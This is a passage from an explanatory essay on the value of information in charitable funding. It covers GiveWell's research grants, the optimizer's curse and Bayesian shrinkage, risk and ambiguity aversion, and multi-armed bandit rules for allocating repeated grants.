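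For No Lean Season, by contrast, new evidence lowered GiveWell's estimate. The programme lent poor farm workers in Bangladesh the money to travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. GiveWell named it a top charity in November 2017, estimating from three small trials that it was roughly five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. A much larger trial, to which GiveWell had contributed $250,000, was already under way. The programme had grown from about 16,000 loan offers in 2016 to 158,000 in 2017, and the researchers found no effect on migration that year. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* describes how it halved its estimate and dropped the charity from its list. A further round in 2018 raised migration by 12 percentage points, compared with 22 to 40 in the earlier trials. Brown says that without this evidence GiveWell would probably have directed $5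 million a year to the programme.

If that money went to something worth five times cash instead of two and a half, a single year's grants repaid GiveWell's contribution about ten times over. Others paid the rest of the trial's cost, so the return on the whole trial was lower. The answer also came only after Good Ventures, a foundation advised by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), had given the programme $11.5 million because of its top-charity status.

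The 2017 trial also did not settle whether the idea was a bad one. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that staff, who had loan targets to meet, had lent to people who would have migrated anyway. Severe flooding might also have caused the result, or the programme might simply not work at scale. GiveWell's estimate fell under any of the three explanations, so the cause hardly mattered for its immediate decision, but it mattered a great deal for anyone deciding whether to repair the programme.

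GiveWell also paid for a study of values. To compare a life saved with a rise in income, GiveWell uses moral weights, numbers for the relative worth of different outcomes. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana about such trade-offs. GiveWell granted $474,374 to scale up the study. In the table, from Brown's slides, one year of doubled consumption for one person has a value of 1.

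| Outcome | GiveWell, 2019 | Survey, value-of-life questions | Survey, choice experiments | GiveWell, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averting the death of a child under 5 | 47 | 143 | 318 | 100 |
| Averting the death of someone aged 5 or over | 85 | 118 | 167 | 100 |

The new weights more than doubled the value of saving a young child relative to raising incomes, which affects every comparison between a vaccination charity and a cash charity, but not a choice between two charities that save children of the same age. The survey's contribution to this change is less clear, because IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* claims only that the findings "played a role", and GiveWell's new figures are below all four of the survey's. The survey's two ways of asking also gave answers for young children that differed by more than a factor of two, and surveying more people would not remove that disagreement.

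### How much GiveWell spends on finding out

GiveWell made 18 information grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, or about 9% of the $427 million it directed that year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. GiveWell expects its total grantmaking to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

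If the trial in Brown's example influenced $20 million a year instead of $10 million, it would be worth 24 times cash. But Coefficient Giving calls its increase a one-off surge, so GiveWell should not assume ten years of grants at the 2026 level when it values a study.

An outside estimate gives some idea of whether 9% is too much. Nolan and colleagues, who put the overall ceiling at 11.3% of the budget, also calculated the most GiveWell should pay to learn the exact value of each charity separately. The values below are in years of doubled consumption per dollar.

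| Charity | Mean | 95% range | Ceiling, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 0.061 | 0.047–0.082 | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 0.052 | 0.014–0.117 | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 0.038 | 0.023–0.062 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.032 | 0.020–0.045 | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 0.0036 | 0.0017–0.0068 | 0% |

Nearly all the value of further study comes from New Incentives. It ranked second to Helen Keller on average, but its range was so wide that it might have been almost twice as good. Later findings suggest that it was the right programme to study. GiveWell later estimated New Incentives at 22 times cash, which would have put it ahead of Helen Keller's mean of about 18. GiveWell (2025) also found less vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria than it had assumed, which weakens the case for Helen Keller's vitamin A programme there.

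GiveDirectly's figure is zero because even the top of its range is about a ninth of Helen Keller's mean, so learning its exact value could not make it the best choice. Nolan, in *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, calculated that the information would be worth buying only if the money at stake were 7 trillion times its cost. A reader correctly objected that this confuses confidence within a model with confidence in the model. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is badly wrong and cash is twice as good as the best alternative, perfect information would be worth about 0.1% of the budget. That is still small, but it is 7 billion times the value Nolan calculated. This is not an argument against GiveWell's pilots with GiveDirectly, which test changes that might make the programme much better.

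The 11.3% covers five charities that GiveWell already knew well, whereas much of the $39 million went on new programmes and new versions of old ones, so it is not a limit on the value of GiveWell's research as a whole. It also compares research with a single pot of money, while a good finding can guide grants for several years. On the other hand, the figure may be too high because Nolan and colleagues let each charity's model use a different value for saving a child's life, as if the same life could be worth more under one programme than another. They suggest lowering their estimates to allow for this, but don't know by how much.

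### Objections and replies

Brown's three examples are all studies that changed something, so they are weak evidence about the average study. At $10 million a year, a decade of GiveWell's new trials costs $100 million, which would do as much good as $1 billion in cash if it went to programmes at the bar. New Incentives alone would offset this if its grants were worth 22 times cash, because the gain over the bar would be about $1.2 billion. If they were worth 11 times cash, the gain would offset only one year of trials.

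GiveWell does publish disappointing results. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes reviews of four past grants. New Incentives had done about twice as well as predicted, and two others had done roughly as expected. The fourth grant paid for chlorine dispensers at water collection points, and only about a third as many people were using them as GiveWell had expected. GiveWell learned this partly by luck, when a study it had funded for another purpose covered some of the same areas in Kenya and found far less chlorine than the charity's own monitoring had. But these reviews mostly cover programmes rather than studies. To answer the objection, GiveWell would need to list every study it has paid for, with its cost and any grant that changed as a result.

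The probability of an update is also a guess, and GiveWell's record of similar guesses is mixed. Its 2025 review of New Incentives lists 21 forecasts made between 2022 and 2024. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better) is about 0.30. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Several of the questions overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate forecasts would be. Still, one miss concerned the kind of input these calculations need. GiveWell put a 75% chance on making a grant of at least $33.2 million to New Incentives by the end of May 2023, but the grant was $12.6 million.

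A guess can still be useful if a large error in it wouldn't change the decision. That is probably true of the eyeglasses trial but isn't true of Brown's example. GiveWell could also guess less by starting with a range for the programme's value and a range for the trial's error, as in the A and B example, and using those to calculate the chance of an update.

One objection is that people use "information value" to excuse weak projects, and I. J. Good's theorem does less to answer this objection than any other. *Getting actual value from info value*, by organisers of student groups in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), describes how this happens. Organisers run a project they don't expect to succeed "for the info value", and they put little effort into it because it is only an experiment. When it fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or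 the execution was bad. The organisers then don't publish the failure, so another group repeats it.

The organisers of a Harvard reading group describe a change of their own that failed. They replaced small assigned groups with two large weekly meetings that anyone could attend, with free pizza. About 20% of the roughly 50 people who signed up came in the first week, compared with about 60% under the old format. The organisers concluded that people don't turn up unless someone expects them. They may well be right, but they compared different terms with different people, and the share who finished fell only from about 15% to 10%, a difference of two or three people. The drop in first-week attendance is large enough to justify going back to the old format.

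The best protection is to write down beforehand what each result would lead to. GiveWell did this for the New Incentives trial, in a plan that also listed what would raise or lower its confidence in the findings. For the eyeglasses trial, it calculated that glasses would need to raise household consumption by about 3% to meet its bar in Bangladesh, and the researchers made the trial large enough to detect an effect of that size. GiveWell also recorded two forecasts that anyone can check later: a 55% chance that the estimated effect would be at least 3%, and a 60% chance that the results would lead it to make at least $10 million in related grants by June 2029.

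### A checklist

Someone who hears that a grant is worth making for its information can ask:

1. Who will use the result, for which decision, and by what date?
2. Which result would change that decision? If nobody can name one in advance, judge the grant only on the good it does directly.
3. Is the study large enough, and run well enough, to tell that result from its opposite?
4. Do the estimates expected after good and bad news average to today's estimate?
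5. What is the break-even probability, and would someone with no stake in the study bet at those odds?
6. Does the study still clear the bar if the gap between the options is half as large, or if half as much money follows?
7. Does the cost include partners' contributions, staff time and keeping the programme alive until the answer arrives?
8. If the project fails, will anyone be able to tell a bad idea from bad execution or a bad year?
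9. Who has promised to publish the result if it is disappointing?
10. If the case rests on past successes, how many other studies did the same funder pay for, and what did they change?

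## Whether to favour the option with less evidence

GiveWell's method gives each programme a single number, so two programmes rated 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers count as equally good, even if ten trials support one figure and one small trial supports the other. Askell argues that people should often prefer to fund the less-tested programme because they would learn more from it, though most would rather fund the better-tested one.

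### The argument from resilience

Askell argues that if two options have the same expected direct value, the one with less evidence is worth more overall. An estimate based on little evidence has low resilience, meaning that new evidence is likely to change it. The more likely the estimate is to change, the more likely it is that learning about the option will change a later decision. The value of that learning adds to the good the money does directly.

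She illustrates resilience with two coins. Nobody has tested the first, which could be biased either way. The second has come up heads in about half of its one million flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both. Suppose each coin then comes up heads five times in a row. Someone who began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely should put the untested coin's chance of heads at 6/7, or about 86%. The tested coin's chance should stay very close to 50%.

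Resilience can also come from a prior. If you saw Askell take the untested coin from a stack of fair ones, your 50% estimate would be resilient before anybody flipped the coin. In the Q&A after the talk, Askell distinguished resilience from having a probability about a probability. Resilience concerns how far you expect your estimate to move after a particular trial, for example from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.2.

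Her main example involves two diseases that doctors can't tell apart, each equally likely. Drug A extends life by ten years in patients with Disease A and does nothing for the others, so it gives five years on average. Drug B does the same for Disease B. Years of trials support both figures. Drug C works on both diseases but has had only one trial. There is a 50% chance that it adds two years and a 50% chance that it adds ten, for an average of six. Each treatment costs $100.

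A doctor who has to choose now should prescribe C. But suppose a $5,000 trial would show for certain whether C adds ten years of life or two. If it adds ten, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it adds two, the doctor switches to A or B, and patients get five. The average rises from 6 to (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 years, a gain of 1.5 years for every later patient. Askell says the trial is worthwhile with more than 2,000 patients, but the threshold based on her own numbers is 200. The $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 treatments with C, which would add 300 years of life on average, so the trial needs 300 / 1.5 = 200 later patients to match that.

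C was already better than A on average in this example, so their expected values weren't equal. If C's good outcome is eight years instead of ten, C and A both average five, and the trial still gains 1.5 years per patient. If the good outcome is seven years, C is worse than A on average, but the trial still gains one year per patient. Another trial of A would gain almost nothing in any of these cases.

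The example supports testing C, which is different from just using it. A doctor who prescribes C without recording the results gives patients the direct benefit but learns nothing. In the seven-year version, giving C to a first group of patients and watching them closely loses half a year per patient compared with A. If this reveals the truth about C, each later patient gains a year, so the test produces a net gain if there are more than half as many later patients as patients in the first group.

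### What the argument needs

The trial is useful only if A or B could turn out to be a better choice than C. If A and B added only one year, C would be the best choice even in its bad case, so the trial would be worthless however fragile the estimate.

There must also be later decisions that the new evidence could improve. In *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) extend the argument to testing moral beliefs by acting on them, such as telling a friend the truth about an unflattering dress to see whether it feels wrong. They concede that someone who will die right after giving the advice has no reason to experiment, unless other people will learn from the result. The same is largely true of a funder that is about to close.

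Finally, somebody has to be able to observe the result and tell what caused it. Suppose the trial of C (in its original two-or-ten version) gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The gain then falls from 1.5 years per patient to 0.5. If the trial is right less than 62.5% of the time, it adds nothing, because C would still look better than A after a bad result. Work to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened may not produce even as much feedback as such a trial.

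In the abstract for her talk, Askell claims only that options with little evidence are "sometimes" better. She tentatively endorses the proposal that people should include the value of information in their assessments from the start.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The case against favouring the option with less evidence is that thin evidence also makes estimates less accurate, and people tend to choose the option with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect it to be worth 0.85 when it is worth zero.

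James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but it weakens less than they first thought. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they consider options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is only 0.07.

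The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chooser expects too much from their decisions but isn't necessarily making bad ones. That is right when all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, the ranking goes wrong too, because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to have a large error in their favour.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this with 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied charities and 200 for the others. Over ten thousand runs, the charity with the highest estimate was a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether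 saved nearly twice as many lives. (The simulated donor gives once and never learns anything, so nothing in the exercise counts in favour of exploring.)

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate V with a prior guess μ about options of that kind:

$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

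Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and σ_true is the standard deviation of the true values among options of that kind. Suppose health programmes avert 5 DALYs per $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and a funder is comparing two of them.

| | Tested programme | Untested programme |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 10 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of its error | 2 | 8 |
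| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted estimate | 9 | 7 |
| Standard deviation that remains | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The untested programme looked 50% better before the correction and looks about 20% worse after it. It would need a raw estimate of 25 to equal the other programme. With this kind of correction, titotal's donor picks a well-studied charity about 90% of the time and does better than with any of the uncorrected strategies.

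Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had made the case for such corrections in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He asks whether you would rather eat at a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars or an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone would choose the old one. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, made a similar correction by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. By that rule, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

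Karnofsky was criticising donors who multiply several guesses together, get an enormous number and treat it as decisive. Suppose the value of one's possible actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a particular action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 falls to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. A fixed discount of 99% would not have the same effect, because a large enough claim would still be large after the discount.

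He also complained that the literal approach gives funders no reason to investigate. That is true if a funder uses only point estimates, but one that puts a probability distribution on each option, as in the calculations for options A and B, can work out how much investigation is worth.

### Adjusting first, then adding the value of learning

The optimizer's curse is a reason to lower the estimate for a thinly tested option. The argument in Askell's *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (2019) applies to options whose estimates are still equal after that adjustment. Her Drug C had a spectacular first trial, and its six-year average is what remains after a sceptical prior has pulled the result down. She also grants that, on a sceptical prior, an intervention may need substantial evidence before it looks much better than doing nothing. In practice, a thinly tested option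 will seldom equal the best-tested one after the adjustment, so the argument matters mostly as a reason to test options that are somewhat behind.

Suppose the funder has $10 million to spend later and could run a trial of either of the two programmes in the table, with an error of 4. By the formula for normal distributions, a trial of the untested programme would be worth the same as spending $300,000 on the tested programme. The same trial of the tested programme would be worth less than $1,000.

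Now suppose the funder can learn just as much from a $1 million pilot grant to the untested programme. The pilot averts 2,000 fewer DALYs than a grant to the tested programme, because it averts 7 DALYs per $1,000 rather than 9. But the information it provides lets later spending avert about 0.27 more DALYs per $1,000. The pilot is therefore the better grant if later spending will exceed about $7.5 million.

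There may be little left to learn about an option whose adjusted estimate is low. Suppose the untested programme belongs to a type that hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 1 around the same mean of 5, and that the error in its estimate is 2. The ratio of the error to the standard deviation is unchanged, so the adjusted estimate is still 7, but the remaining standard deviation is only 0.9, and the same trial would be worth practically nothing. Someone who dismisses a bold claim because "things like this never work" is claiming that their belief is resilient, and can't also say that the option is worth trying for the information.

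### How far to shrink

To shrink an estimate by the right amount, we need to know how much true values vary, but nobody observes the true values. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, David Barry showed how much the result depends on the variation we assume. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity of this kind then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they differ ten-thousandfold.

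The right discount for a high estimate also depends on the shape of the distributions. Ord replied to Karnofsky that he agreed with adjusting for a prior, but that a normal or lognormal prior is wrong for some cases, including the most extravagant claims. The X / (X² + 1) result assumes a normal distribution, which makes a value 100 standard deviations from the mean all but impossible. If true cost-effectiveness is heavy-tailed, a very high estimate is more likely to be real and should be discounted less. It should be discounted more if the errors in the estimates are heavy-tailed.

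A former GiveWell analyst, writing on the blog Coverage Critic (2019), objects that a Bayesian correction settles little when nobody can justify the prior. The correction works best for people with plenty of similar cases. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. A charitable funder has far fewer experiments to learn from than Meta does.

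GiveWell mostly adjusts the inputs to its models by judgement. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes counting only 13% of the income gain found in the main deworming trial, and 74% of the effect that trials found for vitamin A. It takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. GiveWell says it doesn't know whether these adjustments bring it closer to the truth. titotal worries that GiveWell still judges each programme in isolation and ignores the bias from picking those with the highest estimates. But if the adjusted figures are what GiveWell should believe, picking the highest creates no further bias. The danger is an input that someone forgot to adjust. GiveWell found one in its data on insecticide resistance, which it thinks are mostly noise.

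Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for criticising its methods, proposed ranking programmes by the 20th percentile of their estimated range. GiveWell declined because its inputs already include a discount for weak evidence, and the rule would apply a second one. The rule would also discourage learning about untested programmes. If the two programmes in the table had equal adjusted estimates, it would score the untested one 1.5 DALYs lower.

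### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Even a risk-neutral donor should mark down the more uncertain estimate, as *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* points out. Risk aversion is a separate attitude that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. One way to model it is to start from the worst outcome and multiply each possible improvement by the square of its probability, rather than by the probability itself.

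Across many patients, Drug A gives almost exactly five years on average, while Drug C gives everyone either two or ten. A risk-averse doctor values C at 2 + (0.25 × 8) = 4 years, so prescribes A. But if the doctor runs the trial first, patients get ten years if C works well and five if it doesn't, because the doctor can then prescribe A. This doctor values that prospect at 5 + (0.25 × 5) = 6.25 years, so the trial is still attractive.

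Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Suppose the doctor can say only that C's chance of being the good drug is between 20% and 80%, and gives three-quarters of the weight to the most pessimistic average and one-quarter to the most optimistic. C is then worth 4.8 years, slightly less than A, while running the trial first is worth 6.75 years. With either attitude, the doctor would avoid using C untested but would still be willing to test it.

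The two attitudes lead to different choices when a funder must choose between a proven programme and an attempt to change the probability of an extremely good or bad outcome. In the next table, the world has a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, a 5% chance of a wonderful outcome worth +100, and a 90% chance of an outcome worth 0. Each programme adds 1 unit of value on average. The ambiguity-averse funder thinks that the second and third programmes could shift the probabilities by anything from zero to two percentage points.

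| Programme | Value to a risk-averse funder | Value to an ambiguity-averse funder |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a small, certain benefit if neither extreme happens | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cuts the chance of catastrophe by one point | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Raises the chance of the wonderful outcome by one point | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the options do equal good on average, risk aversion favours insurance against catastrophe over the proven health programmes that people often use it to defend. Favouring a proven programme over both of the other options requires ambiguity aversion.

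Risk aversion can also justify splitting a gift. Suppose each $100 given to either of two charities does 1 or 2 units of good, with even odds. A risk-neutral donor with $200 has no reason to divide it. The risk-averse donor values $200 to one charity at 2.5 and an even split at 2.63, or at 3 if one charity succeeds exactly when the other fails. However, if other donors have already put plenty into the first charity, the way to hedge is to give everything to the second. Askell gives large donors a different reason to spread their money, which is that the first grants to an option may teach much more than later ones. (Rules for repeated choice address how to divide the money.)

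Philosophers disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable, and *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that it is desirable. Askell suspects that many people who say they can't give a probability do have one, but hold back because they expect it to change soon. If so, their reluctance reflects the low resilience of that probability, and investigation would help. For people whose beliefs really are imprecise, Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer theories that permit refusing free evidence over theories that sometimes require refusing it.

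## Learning from repeated grants: multi-armed bandit models

In the examples so far, a trial or pilot grant comes before a single decision. Most funders choose again every year, and each grant can do some good and help them decide where the next one should go. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it.

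In each round the funder picks one option, sees a reward and picks again. Each option has an average reward that the funder doesn't know. The usual measure of a rule for choosing is its regret, the reward lost by not using the best option from the start. Over n rounds it is

$$R(n) = E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\big)\Big]$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ with the subscript I_t is the average reward of the option used in round t. If the best programme averts 9 DALYs per $1,000 and a funder gives three grants of $1,000 to one that averts 6, its regret is 9 DALYs. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), William Thompson worked on such problems in 1933 and Herbert Robbins introduced regret in 1952.

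### Two grants

Suppose a funder will make two equal grants. A known option succeeds half the time. An untested option has some fixed chance of success, and the funder thinks every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The untested option's expected chance of success is therefore also 50%, so a funder with only one grant to make would have no reason to prefer either option.

With two grants, it should try the untested option first. This succeeds half the time. After a success, Bayes' rule puts the chance of another success at 2/3, so the funder stays. After a failure the chance is 1/3, so the funder switches to the known option. The expected number of successes is

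$$0.5 + \Big(0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\Big) + (0.5 \times 0.5) = 1.083$$

Using the known option twice gives 1.0. Using the known option first and the untested one second also gives 1.0, because no grant remains in which to use what was learned.

The extra 0.083 is the bonus that options with less evidence get in Askell's argument. It makes the untested option worth trying first even against a somewhat better rival that succeeds up to 55.6% of the time. With three grants to make, the limit rises to about 59%.

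### Three rules for longer problems

Checking every possible sequence of grants and results soon becomes impractical, so people use simpler rules.

John Gittins published one in 1979. The Gittins index scores each option by the best rate of reward the funder could get from it, given freedom to stop using it at any point:

$$G = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t X_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]}$$

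Here X_t is the reward in round t, and τ is the number of rounds before stopping, which can depend on the results so far. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. In the two-grant example, with no discounting, the best plan is to stop after a failure. That plan averages 0.833 successes over 1.5 rounds, and 0.833 / 1.5 is the 55.6% above. The funder calculates an index for every option, funds the option with the highest index, updates that index and repeats.

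The next table gives the index of an option with a uniform prior. The last column assumes that the alternative is known to succeed half the time. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces Gittins's values for the first row, although it wrongly counts the prior's one success and one failure as real results. The other rows come from the same calculation at higher discount factors.

| Discount factor | Rounds that effectively count | Index before any trial | Index after one failure | Failures in a row before giving up |
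|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 or 2 (nearly a tie) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 3 |

A funder that makes annual grants and discounts at 4% a year has a discount factor of about 0.96. If the funder also has a 20% chance each year of closing, or of its findings going out of date, the factor falls to about 0.77 and it should explore much less. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for extremely patient funders and normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index approaches a quantile of the funder's beliefs about an option's value. At a discount factor of 0.99, the funder believes there is a 99% chance that the option's value is below this quantile.

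Gittins proved that his rule is the best possible if the options are independent, only the option in use changes, the prior is right, and discounting continues at a constant rate forever. The proof no longer applies when there is a fixed last round (Lattimore 2015, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*). A version of the index adapted to the number of rounds left is still optimal in one special case, a choice between one unknown option and one known one. The tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) finds that the index often works well in harder problems too.

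An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule needs no prior. After trying every option once, the funder adds a bonus for ignorance to each option's average so far, and picks the highest total:

$$U_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here N is the number of grants so far and n_i is the number that went to option i. Suppose option A has succeeded in 40 of 80 grants and option B in 8 of 20. A scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84 and B scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the next grant goes to B. If B continued to succeed 40% of the time, it would receive about 29 more grants before A received another.

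This version of the rule assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and Lattimore notes that no rule that works reasonably well on every problem can do better in the long run. Few funders make enough comparable grants to reach the long run. The rule also does not depend on when the funder will stop. As the last round approaches, Lattimore's version of the Gittins index falls towards the option's plain average, while the UCB bonus for an unused option keeps rising.

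In Thompson sampling, the funder draws one value at random from its beliefs about each option and funds the option with the highest draw, so each option's chance of a grant equals the probability that it is the best. In the two-grant example, the untested option has a 50% chance of the first grant. If it receives that grant, its chance of the second is 75% after a success and 25% after a failure. The expected total is 1.02 successes, less than the 1.083 from the best plan, because the funder still explores in the last round. But Thompson sampling is easy to compute and works in many settings where Gittins's theorem fails. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) presents this as the method's main attraction.

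A funder can also adjust how much it explores to the money it has left. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), AI agents dividing a research budget among competing plans did better when the amount of exploration depended on the remaining budget than when it was fixed at any of three levels.

### Choosing once at the end

These rules count the good done in every round. But a government that tests six versions of a programme on a few thousand people, and then offers one to millions, cares almost entirely about the final choice. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification.

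Thompson sampling suits it badly. Once one option looks best, nearly everyone receives it, so the experimenter learns little more about the close rivals. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, propose a correction that they call exploration sampling. If p is the current probability that an option is best, its share of the next wave of participants is

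$$q_i = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}$$

If three options have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% of being the best, Thompson sampling allocates in those proportions. Exploration sampling gives them 48%, 38% and 14%, and it never gives the leader more than half. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the use of exploration sampling in a 17-wave experiment with about 10,000 people in India, which compared six ways of recruiting farmers to an advice service.

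The method's theoretical support is weaker than the original paper claimed. Other researchers found a counterexample to the paper's result on how fast expected losses shrink, and Kasy and Sautmann replaced that result in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"* (2021).

With only two options, the experimenter shouldn't favour one for being ahead. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review, describes a proof by Kato that, for a broad class of outcomes, the best design gives more trials to the option with more variable results. Many funders can manage only two waves of trials. Higbee (2026), in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, shows how to use the results of the first wave to design the second around the policy decision it will inform. The design problem can't be solved exactly, but his large-sample approximation suggests that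 this approach could bring large gains for a programme that pays families who meet certain conditions.

An experimenter can compromise between benefiting the participants and making a good final choice. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, study a rule that gives the leading option a fixed share of the trials and divides the rest among plausible challengers. Lowering the leading option's share can make an experiment much shorter with almost no increase in total regret. However, their example uses a population of 100 million, and they warn that the theory does not suit small populations, expensive experiments or differences too small to detect. Charitable funders often face at least one of these conditions.

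### An experiment with charities

*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules for choosing which charity to show each person. About 3,000 people answered questions about themselves, and each then saw one of eight charities. They rated, from −10 to 10, how people like them would feel if the researchers gave $1,000 to that charity, but gave no money themselves.

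In the learning phase, the researchers recruited ten batches of about 150 people. After each batch, they used a rule to update the odds of showing each charity to each kind of person. They had modified the rule to keep a minimum chance for every charity, so that none dropped out too early, and, at the end, to include only the four it had favoured most.

The researchers then tested the results on new participants. The average rating was 4.7 when everyone was shown Greenpeace, the best single choice, and 5.7 when charities were matched to people's answers. The gain came from the group matched with the National Rifle Association, who rated it 4.3 points above Greenpeace. For 125 people matched with Planned Parenthood, Greenpeace would have been better by 2.1 points. The experiment also favored matching because the researchers had left out the Salvation Army, which liberals and conservatives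 both liked. In a pilot that included the Salvation Army, matching was not clearly better than showing it to everyone.

The researchers compared the rules by running each one many times on simulated people based on the pilot data. Thompson sampling, exploration sampling and a top-two rule like Qin and Russo's all led to slightly worse final choices than assigning charities evenly at random. Compared with random assignment, the modified rule improved final choices by about 1% and reduced regret during the experiment by about 20%, so it mainly benefited the people in the experiment. A funder that only wants to identify the best charity could reasonably run an ordinary randomized trial.

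### Where grants differ from slot machines

A funder can treat each programme as an option, each standard-sized grant as a play, and the good done as the reward. Causes fit the bandit model less well, because a grant to a cause pays for only one intervention within it. If that intervention fails, the funder learns much less about the cause than about the intervention.

Grants also break the standard assumptions in other ways. The table gives the variant of the model that handles each difficulty.

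| Difficulty | Example | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Results arrive late | A trial takes three years but grants are annual | Delayed-feedback bandits |
| Nobody sees the reward itself | A lobbying grant produces meetings, but its effect on the law is unclear | Partial monitoring |
| Options change while the funder isn't using them | Mosquitoes become resistant to an insecticide | Restless bandits |
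| Options appear or disappear | A new charity starts, or an old one closes | Arm-acquiring and sleeping bandits |
| One result is informative about other options | Two charities run similar programmes | Contextual bandits |
| One grant alters what another achieves | Nets leave fewer malaria cases for a medicine to prevent | Combinatorial bandits, in part |
| Returns fall as funding grows | A charity reaches the neediest villages first | Rotting bandits |
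| Returns rise as funding grows | A new technology improves with investment | Improving bandits |

Partial monitoring still requires some link between what the funder sees and the good that the grant does. Without one, the funder can't learn which grants do more good, whatever rule it uses. Delay is easier to handle, but it leaves fewer later grants that can use the result. Diminishing returns can justify spreading money across several options even if the funder has nothing left to learn.

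Options whose reward increases each time someone uses them call for more patience, because a poor first year is weak evidence of how rewarding they could eventually become. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) studies such options and gives the choice of a research area as an example.

### A simulated charity funder

*The Funder's Meta-Problem*, by the economist Karim Naguib (2023), models a situation closer to a charity funder's. A funder faces ten programmes over 15 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. At each step it can fund one programme and evaluate either the same one or another. Each programme has a fixed average effect, but its actual effect varies randomly around that average from step to step, so a single early study might reflect an unusually good period. The funder starts with one observation of each programme. It never directly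 observes the good it does and has to infer this from evaluations.

Naguib compared four policies for choosing what to evaluate:

- never re-evaluate anything;
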